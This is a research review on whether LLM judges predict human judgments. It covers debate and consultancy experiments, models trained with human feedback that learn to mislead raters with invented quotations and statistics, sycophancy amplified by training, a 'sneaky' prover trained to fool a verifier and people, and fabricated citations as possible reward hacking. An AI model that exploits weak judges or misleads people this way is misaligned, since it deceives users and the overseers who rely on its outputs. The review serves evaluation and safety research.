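Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on factual claims about Covid-19. Of the 68 participants, half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of them. Each person judged a claim true or false, exchanged three rounds of messages with one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate), and judged it again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Only models judged the study's claims about climate change.

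The small average change under consultancy conceals two large effects in opposite directions. Combining the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report gives these totals:

| Adviser argued for | Sessions | People right before | People right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right verdict | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong verdict | 230 | 61% | 37% |

People's acceptance of the adviser's verdict rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. By the signal detection formulas, their criterion moved 0.64 toward acceptance, while *d′* rose only from 0.58 to 0.67. Cai and colleagues' LLM judges showed the same pattern when they read plain justifications. A one-sided case seems to make both people and LLM judges more lenient without making them much better at spotting errors. However, the adviser could cite sources and answer questions, whereas Cai and colleagues' judges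 read a fixed text.

People also differed in how easily the adviser misled them. A wrong adviser cut accuracy from 64% to 29% among participants with mainstream views and from 58% to 47% among skeptics. With only 34 people in each group, a few unusual participants could account for part of the gap.

People's stated confidence was also less accurate after consultancy than after debate. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier penalty of 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. They appear to have computed it from a single probability. If so, a person who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

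### Whether GPT-4o and people made the same mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same claims as people, under the same format. After debate, its verdicts agreed with people's 67.9% of the time. Both were right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed on only 58% of claims if their mistakes had been unrelated. GPT-4o and people tended to go wrong on the same claims, which Zhu and colleagues' judges and students did not clearly do. Much of this overlap may occur because some claims are hard for everyone.

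Under consultancy, which is closer to rating than debate is, GPT-4o agreed with people 52.2% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 64.7% when the researchers gave GPT-4o a participant's demographic profile and beliefs about Covid-19. After debate, agreement was 66.1%, and the profile made no such difference.

With the profiles, GPT-4o was also more accurate after debate than the people it was imitating, at 78.5% when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 70.1% for people. A prompt can thus give a model someone's opinions without their susceptibility to bad arguments, which a study of misleading answers needs to reproduce.

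### Correcting a wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments that few know well. Participants chose between two statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

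| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right statement, and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy with a single adviser, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the right statement, and 18 of the 41 who had been right switched to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did.

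As a rough illustration of how the extra confidence affected the log score, suppose every participant's credence in the chosen statement equaled the group's average confidence. Consultancy would then have lowered the average score from −1.01 to −1.20 bits, and debate would have raised it from −1.06 to −1.02. With confidence unchanged, debate would have raised the score to −0.98, so the rise in confidence would have offset about two-fifths of the gain. The real gain from debate was probably larger, because people who were more confident afterwards were also right more often.

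Comparing models with people was harder because the models already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues therefore put a false general belief in some models' prompts, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among people who already held such a belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate. Among models with a false belief in the prompt, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.7% to 26.8% for GPT-4o, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2.

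That comparison is between mistakes people made on their own and mistakes the models were told to make. The prompt asked the model to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may interpret these instructions as conflicting. A model that keeps its false belief may be following the first instruction.

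They also ran the models without an assigned belief, which allows a fairer comparison. The table counts how often each judge changed its own answer after a debate when that answer was wrong, and how often it did so when the answer was right.

| Judge | Wrong at first | Corrected | Right at first | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 10 (63%) | 180 | 11 (6%) |
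| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 13 (43%) | 168 | 2 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 6 (43%) | 184 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 8 (30%) | 171 | 11 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 5 (18%) | 162 | 17 (10%) |

Together, the five models corrected 42 of their 115 mistakes, or 37%, close to the 35% for people. The counts are small, and the verdicts are not independent because each model judged nearly every debate twice, once with the arguments in each order. The models' remaining mistakes may also have been on harder questions. Still, these models seem to have been about as likely as people to correct their own mistakes.

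The title's claim holds better for the three small open models that Carro and colleagues tested. Without an assigned belief, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also lost accuracy, though not significantly. These models tended to favor whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 42.4% when it spoke second. It is therefore essential to average over both orders when using small models as receivers.

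Carro and colleagues suggest that Khan and colleagues' model judges gained more from debate than their own because Khan's judges could not see the text, so they started near chance and the debaters had information to give them. Raters can be in either position, depending on whether they could have worked out the answer themselves.

People's stated confidence rose after both formats, whereas the five larger models became less confident after debate when they had an assigned belief, by 1 to 8 points, even where their accuracy improved. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the small open models, grew more confident when its prompt contained a false belief. When Gemini 3 Flash had a false belief in its prompt, its accuracy rose only from 6.1% to 7.6% after debate, but its average confidence fell from 95.8 to 87.4. If that confidence is read as a credence in the false statement, the model's credence in the truth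 rose from about 4% to about 13%, a gain of 1.6 bits that barely shows in its accuracy.

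## Studies that train a model against a judge and test it on people

The debaters and advisers in the persuasion experiments had not trained against the people or models that judged them. Training against a judge makes whatever it scores highly more common in the answers. So a judge that agrees with people about ordinary answers can still disagree with them about the answers that training produces.

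### Agreement before and after training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much training changes the share of answers that have some trait. They assume that training reaches the ideal trade-off between a high score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the trait appears in a share *p* of the starting model's answers and a share *p′* afterwards, then

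$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *r* is the score, and β sets how hard training pushes for a higher score. The average of $e^{\beta r}$ is *m*₁ over answers with the trait, *m*₀ over answers without it, and *Z* over all answers.

Suppose a judge and a group of raters agree on every answer except those with an invented quotation, which make up 1% of the starting model's answers. Suppose also that an invented quotation raises the judge's score for an answer by 4 points. With β at 1, training raises the share of such answers to 36%, so agreement falls from 99% to 64%. With β at 2, the share rises to 97% and agreement falls to 3%. An investigator who compared the judge with people only before training would have seen almost no problem.

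People may also like the trait that the judge rewards. Shapira and colleagues trace the effect to the raters. If raters tend to favor answers that agree with a user's false belief, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices will score those answers higher, and training will make them more common. The judge and the raters then continue to agree while both approve more wrong answers. Whether training against a judge misleads people depends on whether people share the weakness that training exploits in the judge.

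*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarizers to varying degrees against a reward model and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models can also give high scores to text that people find meaningless.

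### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues looked for weaknesses that people share with the automatic judge. They distinguish three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an answer is correct, and the human reward depends on whether a rater with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, and the language model learns only from it. Because developers build this substitute from people's judgments, Wen and colleagues expected that a model that learned to exploit the training reward would also get better at fooling people.

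The reading task used stories of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. A version of Llama 2 7B had to pick an answer and argue for it. One training reward came from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another from a general reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a small coding model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem, and each problem had about 34 tests.

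For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters checked each program by writing two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, which was higher than the 0.49 for true correctness and close to the 0.63 between two raters.

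When raters are noisy, a rule can predict one rater almost as well as another rater does and still miss some of what the raters agree on. By the correction for noise used earlier, a rule that captured everything the raters had in common would have a correlation of about 0.79 with any one of them. The actual rule's correlation of 0.59 with a single rater corresponds to about 0.74 with their shared opinion, so a program could still score well under the rule and poorly with the raters.

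The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Wen and colleagues had recruited more people and dropped those who did badly during practice, including readers who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, so a typical crowd of raters might be easier to mislead.

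### How training changed the raters' verdicts

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the raters' verdicts considerably.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
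| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the reward model for arguments, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each row. These rates rose by 18 to 24 points, and the standard error of each rise is about 7 points if one person rated each answer.

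In the reading task, restricting the comparison to these questions also keeps the answer the same, because there were only two options and a model that was wrong both times chose the same one. Only the argument differed, so the rise measures how much more convincing the trained model's argument for the same false answer was. In Sobel's terms, the baseline is another message that the sender could have sent.

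If correctness doesn't change, each additional approval of a wrong answer adds an error and each additional approval of a right answer removes one. Comparing the changes in approvals and errors therefore shows whether right or wrong answers gained the approvals. In the programming task, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all of the net increase was for wrong programs. As a share of all answers, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 8.4 points with the Chatbot Arena reward, and approvals of right answers by about 1 point. With the reward model for arguments, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 4.8.

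Wen and colleagues' raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because training removed flaws that had helped them spot the wrong answers. This is worse than the pattern among Cai and colleagues' judges, which accepted right and wrong answers more often by similar amounts when they read explanations. Before training, Wen and colleagues' reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with invented quotations and statistics that raters found convincing. In the programming task, the trained model wrote one wrong program that passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

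Reduced effort by the raters does not explain the results. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The results also don't come from a few gullible raters, since the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people rate 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The reading model's explanations were not very convincing, presumably because the training didn't reward persuasion, and they left many raters unsure. The effect therefore depends on what the reward measures, not on reinforcement learning alone.

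### The raters' confidence

Each rater chose one of five levels of confidence that the answer was correct, from 0% to 100%. After the model's training, more raters on the reading task were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in raters who were 75% sure.

Wen and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as true probabilities, which calculating the loss in bits would require. In the programming task, the payments rewarded raters for overstating their confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" always earned $2. If a rater gave a verdict a probability *p* of being right, the expected payment was 1 + 8*p* dollars at full confidence and 2 + 2*p* at 75%, so full confidence paid more whenever *p* was above 1/6. Even a rater who thought either verdict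 equally likely would expect $5 from choosing one at full confidence, compared with $2 for answering "unsure".

The study measured raters' verdicts well but hardly measured their credences. Many raters chose 75%, so evidently not all of them chose the confidence that paid best, but nobody can tell how much of a stated 100% came from belief and how much from the payment. The reading task paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so it also gave raters no reason to report their confidence accurately. The study had no prior in the sense used for judges, because raters always saw the argument along with the answer.

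### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the reported effect came from an unrealistic training setup. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how far this experiment's results apply to ordinary training.

They had intended to build on the study. When they reran its code for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. The trained model also gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time.

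The cause was in the code, which cut each story to about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and cut versions of each story, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that the cut version didn't contain enough to settle the question. To check GPT-4o, they also had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it was right at least 92% of the time. The language model therefore had to guess most answers, whatever the reward.

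The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could not check quotations. It could only score how convincing an argument sounded, so a convincing argument for the wrong option could score as well as one for the right option.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They report that accuracy in the original study went from about 52% to about 50%.

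To test how much the missing text mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But it did not fall as it had in the original setup, which suggests that the older model or its prompts contributed to that fall.

This last result is weaker evidence against Wen and colleagues' findings than it looks. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward) if the reward rises and accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still learn to argue more persuasively.

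### The reply, and what remains untested

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen replied that the limited information was deliberate. Wen's reasons were that real raters often can't check everything, and that human judges in earlier work by Khan and colleagues on the same kind of question hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that Wen's paper never explains the choice. An appendix to the paper lists what the reward models received, and the story is not on the list, but the main text does not discuss the omission.

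The reply is a better defense of the rater's position than of the reward model's. A 5,000-token story takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a rater with three minutes could read perhaps a fifth of it. But a rater could look for a particular quotation, which the reward model could not do. Cutting the stories for the language model is harder to defend, because a developer who wants correct answers would not withhold the text that contains them.

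The critique also has limits, which its writers acknowledge. They reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight large graphics processors for about three days. They did not retrain with the reward model for arguments, though it was not given the story either. In the programming task, they found that the setup cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not test whether fixing these problems would change the result.

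Most importantly for whether people are misled, they did not repeat the human ratings. An accuracy of 72% leaves 28% of answers wrong, and those may be more convincing than the wrong answers before training. If people accepted 70% of them, as in the original study, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions, compared with about 22% for the original starting model. Training would then have slightly reduced how often people were misled, while making each remaining error more misleading. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from a model whose errors had become no more convincing.

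### Two receivers with different evidence

The dispute is easier to understand with the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which an evaluator sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest from its beliefs. They define the overestimation error of a course of events as

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\ \hat{G}(s) - G(s)\bigr)$$

where *G* is the true value and *Ĝ* is the evaluator's estimate from what it can see. If an answer is worth 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and the evaluator simply accepts or rejects it, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. This is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong, which is the quantity in the calculation above.

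Lang and colleagues' theory has one evaluator, whose feedback the training reward reproduces. Wen and colleagues' reading task had two evaluators. The reward model received only the argument, while the human rater also had a few minutes with the story. Training raised the scores the reward model gave, and the researchers then measured the errors of the raters, who had more evidence.

Whether a deception that works on one receiver also works on another depends on what each can check. A reward model that isn't given the story won't penalize an invented quotation. A rater who looks for the quotation in the story will catch it, and in that case the reward model's error doesn't predict the rater's. A rater who runs out of time is in nearly the same position as the reward model and will probably make the same mistake. The high false positive rates suggest that many raters either ran out of time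 or did not look.

Wen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a model trained against a judge with little information can mislead hurried people who have more. They are weaker evidence about reward models that receive the same documents as the raters, the practice Chandna and colleagues consider sensible. If a justification misleads a judge but not a person, and only the person had the story, an investigator can't tell whether the two reason differently or just saw different information.

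Knowing what an evaluator could see can also help a developer correct for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues show that if the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs, the evaluator's choices determine the true value of each course of events up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. For example, a clean screen could mean either that the assistant did nothing or that it hid a failed installation, and the evaluator's choices about that screen reveal only an average of the two values, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. Choices about other screens may supply the missing information. If they don't, no amount of feedback from that evaluator will reveal how bad the hidden failure is. In practice, a developer rarely knows an evaluator's beliefs well enough to use this method.

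### Training a model to fool a verifier

In another study, the judge and the raters had the same evidence, because everything needed to check a solution to a math problem is in the problem and the solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math. The smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely a solution was to be correct. The larger one, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded most for solutions that the verifier scored highly and that were correct in the "helpful" role or wrong in the "sneaky" role.

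In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds, and then trained the prover against the new verifier. Unlike a fixed receiver, this verifier adapted to the prover between rounds. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's errors became subtler.

People with limited time then checked solutions from different rounds. Their accuracy fell on the sneaky prover's solutions and rose on the helpful prover's. Solutions that were harder for the small model to see through were also harder for people, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues.

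This is the most direct evidence that training a model to mislead a judge can also make it better at misleading people. The experiment deliberately rewarded wrong answers, so it measures how well deception transfers, not how often ordinary training produces it. The trend over rounds also doesn't establish that the same solutions fooled both the verifier and the people, because subtler errors are harder for everyone and both could get worse while making different mistakes. Most adults find grade-school arithmetic easy with enough time, so the time limit probably matters a lot.

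Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a prover only for correctness. It became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate, even though the reward did not favor fooling anyone. So a rise in people's errors after training is not enough to show that the model learned to mislead them. An investigator also needs to know whether people became more willing to accept wrong answers or just less able to follow the solutions.

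### Fake citations

Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension model misled its raters partly by inventing evidence, and ordinary chatbots also invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether post-training encourages models to invent sources because graders reward answers that look well supported. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

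The study put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models. The models came from three families, each tested after pretraining, after training to imitate example answers, after preference training, and at final release. The study used databases and an LLM judge with web search to check whether the cited works existed. In a hand-checked sample, 78% of the citations that this process labeled fabricated were fabricated, and it caught 78% of the fabricated ones. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

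| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Pretrained models rarely cite anything, so their low figures don't show that they cite accurately. Length alone doesn't explain the rise in the trained models, which produced far fewer fabrications when a prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources than when it asked for citations. When Naboulsi added three more models, the trained models' rise was almost unchanged, but one of the four pretrained models now fabricated more when asked for citations.

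Other results fit reward hacking less well. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about obscure but real works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest. Fabrication rose steeply on all kinds of question, with no significant extra rise on questions about obscure works. The twelve-model design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Most of the increase in fabrication had already appeared by the end of imitation training, which involves no reward model. Trained models may simply be more likely to follow instructions, and so supply citations on request whether or not they have any.

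To see whether a careless grader would reward this, Naboulsi built a simple judge that used four surface features of an answer's citations, including their number, and never checked whether the citations existed. It preferred the final OLMo 2 model's answers to the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all those pairs were ties. The judge's preference therefore came from the number of citations, not from convincing detail. Naboulsi trained the judge on answers from another model family, half of them from further-trained models. If the labels recorded which half each answer came from, the 86% mainly shows that further training increases citations in both families.

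Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven." The study did not change the reward during training, and no human raters judged the answers, so it can't show that a grader's carelessness caused the fabrications or that the fabrications misled anyone. A test on people would also have to specify the state, meaning what the readers' beliefs are about. If a fake citation raises a reader's credence in a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the reader gains 0.68 bits about the answer but now holds a false belief about the source. A test that asked raters only whether the answer seemed correct would measure the gain and miss the false belief.

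## Estimating the effect on people from judge credences

In Naboulsi's study, a judge favored answers with many citations, but no humans rated the answers. We can learn about people from results like this only if the judge's reactions predict human reactions. "Predict" can mean several things here, and each requires different data.

### What "predict" can mean

Suppose a justification for a wrong answer lowers a judge's log score by 1.26 bits. An investigator might conclude that the justification also misleads people, that the model that wrote it misleads people more than other models do, or that the model's latest training made it more misleading.

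| Claim | Data it needs | One observation is |
|---|---|---|
| The same answers mislead both | Credence shifts of the judge and of people on the same answers | An answer |
| The same models mislead both more | Average shifts of both for many models | A model |
| Training moves both in the same direction | The change in both averages over many training runs | A training run |

A thousand answers from a model before training and a thousand after it are plenty for the claim about answers, but they give only one observation of the effect of training. Wen and colleagues studied three settings, which give three such observations.

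If training makes every justification more fluent, and fluent text makes both people and the judge more credulous, the judge will track the effect of training on people even if it is fooled by different answers. Conversely, a judge may agree with people before training and diverge from them afterwards, as in the earlier example of invented quotations.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that counts strokes takes years, so many trials of blood pressure treatments instead measure blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that matters to patients. In a study of misleading answers, training is the treatment, the judge's shift in credence is the surrogate, and the shift in people's credence is the outcome.

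The statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal conditions for a surrogate in 1989. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies a common version of them to a multiple sclerosis drug. Translated to judges, they are:

1. Training changes how much the answers mislead people.
2. Training changes how much the answers mislead the judge.
3. Answers that mislead the judge more also tend to mislead people more.
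4. Once we know how far an answer moved the judge, knowing whether it came from before or after training tells us nothing more about how far it moves people.

Training against a judge is likely to break the last condition. For example, a trained model's invented quotations may score as highly as the untrained model's sound arguments but convince fewer of the raters who can check them. A small study can also appear to satisfy the condition when it doesn't. Researchers usually check that the treatment's remaining effect is not statistically significant, and with few raters almost no effect reaches significance.

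Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, call Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. They ask for evidence that patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes, and that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. Blood pressure drugs have such evidence from 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants. Cancer surrogates often lack it. In one review they cite, 52% of the cancer surrogates used in trials had a correlation of 0.7 or less between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival. Evidence for a surrogate may not carry over to a new kind of treatment, so a judge that predicted people's reactions under one training reward might not do so under another.

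Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this reasoning to companies that want to release product changes based on a judge's scores, without testing them on users. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition can hold on individual cases without a reliable relationship across treatments, and vice versa. For example, the judge's credence might determine people's credence within every training run, but by a different rule each time. One run might teach the model to write longer answers, which raise both credences, while the next teaches it to add citations, which raise the judge's credence but lower people's. The judge's average shift would then not show whether people's credence rose or fell on average.

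Even a strong relationship leaves a lot of uncertainty. In Schultzberg's main numerical example, changes in the judge's score explain 60% of the variation in the effects on users. With realistic measurement noise, a company would see only 24% in its records. Even if the company knew the true relationship and accepted a 10% risk of error, it could decide only about 20% of changes from the judge's score and would have to test the rest on users.

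The result was much weaker on real data. Schultzberg had GPT-4o mini rate headlines from 183 experiments by the website Upworthy and compared the changes in rating with the changes in clicks. After a correction for noise, the changes in rating explained about 2% of the variation in the changes in clicks. The judge had rated how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, not how tempting it was. An investigator could make a similar mistake by using a judge's rating of how good an answer is to estimate whether people believe it.

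### Correcting the judge's acceptance rate

An easier goal is to estimate one number for one model, the share of its wrong answers that people accept. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two rates:

- *q*₁ is the share of the answers people accept that the judge also accepts.
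- *q*₀ is the share of the answers people reject that the judge also rejects.

If people accept a share θ of the wrong answers, the judge's acceptance rate *p* consists of the answers both accept and those that only the judge accepts:

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The investigator has people and the judge rate the same small sample, estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from it, and then uses the judge alone to rate as many other answers as needed. If *q*₁ is 0.8, *q*₀ is 0.7 and the judge accepts 55% of the wrong answers, the estimated share of wrong answers that people accept is (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.50.

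Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and estimate how often a model is right. Here the aim is to estimate the human verdict itself, even when it is mistaken, so the sample should contain only answers that an answer key marks as wrong. Including right answers would distort the rates, because among answers that people reject, a knowledgeable judge will probably accept a larger share of the right ones than of the wrong ones.

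The formula doesn't always save effort. With 200 human ratings, half of them acceptances, the corrected estimate in the example has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for the plain share of acceptances among those ratings. Lee and colleagues show that if *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, the correction can be more precise than the human ratings alone only when both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. With a typical judge, the formula therefore saves effort mainly when one human-rated sample can be used for many models.

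### How training against the judge breaks the correction

Reusing a sample is safe only if the judge's error rates stay the same. They would change if, for example, a developer trained the model against the judge and the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts but people still reject.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers people accept | 0.50 | 0.50 |
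| *q*₁ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *q*₀ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Estimate for people, old sample | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Estimate for people, new sample | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using the old sample makes people appear much easier to mislead than before, although nothing about them has changed. The judge's rate rose by 10 points, and the formula doubled that rise because it divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.5. The error would be larger with a weaker judge.

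A reused sample can also hide a real change. If people's acceptance rose to 0.70 but the new persuasion worked less well on the judge, so that *q*₁ fell to 0.66, the judge's rate would stay at 0.55 and the formula would again give 0.50. This is most likely with a judge that was not used in the training.

Lee and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased when the share of answers that people accept changes but the judge's error rates don't. They warn that those rates might change with an answer's length or style or with the type of prompt, and training often changes length and style.

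Reusing a rated sample can fail even when no one has trained against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With one rated sample used for both models, the formula put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 behind with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 at 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. These figures concern correctness, not people's beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same.

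Fiedler recommends measuring *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 separately for each model before sharing a sample. This requires human ratings for every model, which removes much of the benefit of sharing. The check can also fail. On math questions, it found no clear difference in this quantity between the models, yet the shared sample put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, though the two models were almost exactly level.

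Small differences in the judge's error rates between versions can also distort the estimated effect. In an example from Schultzberg, a judge recognizes 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If it recognizes only 87% of the good outputs from a new version, a real improvement of 2 percentage points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. Rating more outputs makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

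One partial remedy, suggested by Lee and colleagues, is to estimate the error rates separately for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows the rates to vary across parts of the test set. Separate rates work if the investigator has listed the traits that training changes. If a model learns a trick nobody listed, the estimate will still be wrong, so the safe course is to collect new human ratings for each trained model.

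### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to rate some of each model's answers anyway, their average rating is already an estimate, and the judge can make it more precise. Prediction-powered inference is a method for doing this. In the version called PPI++, which Fiedler tested, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{p}_{\text{all}} - \bar{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar{Y}$ is people's acceptance rate on the sample, $\bar{p}_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's rate on the same sample, and $\bar{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate on a much larger set of answers. Suppose people accept 52% of 200 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 58% of those 200 but 55% of 10,000. The sampled answers were probably more convincing than average, so the method adjusts people's acceptance rate downward. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 0.52 + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.58) = 0.505.

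PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with people's gets a λ of zero. Here are the standard errors in percentage points for the judge in the earlier example, with 200 new human ratings each time and an unlimited number of judge ratings:

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
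| PPI++ | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Correction formula | 6.1 | 10.7 |

Before training, the judge improves the estimate as much as about 68 extra human ratings would, and afterwards as much as about 22. The estimate remains sound, but PPI++ needs new ratings after training, just as the formula does. With the old sample, it would estimate people's acceptance after training as 0.55 instead of 0.50.

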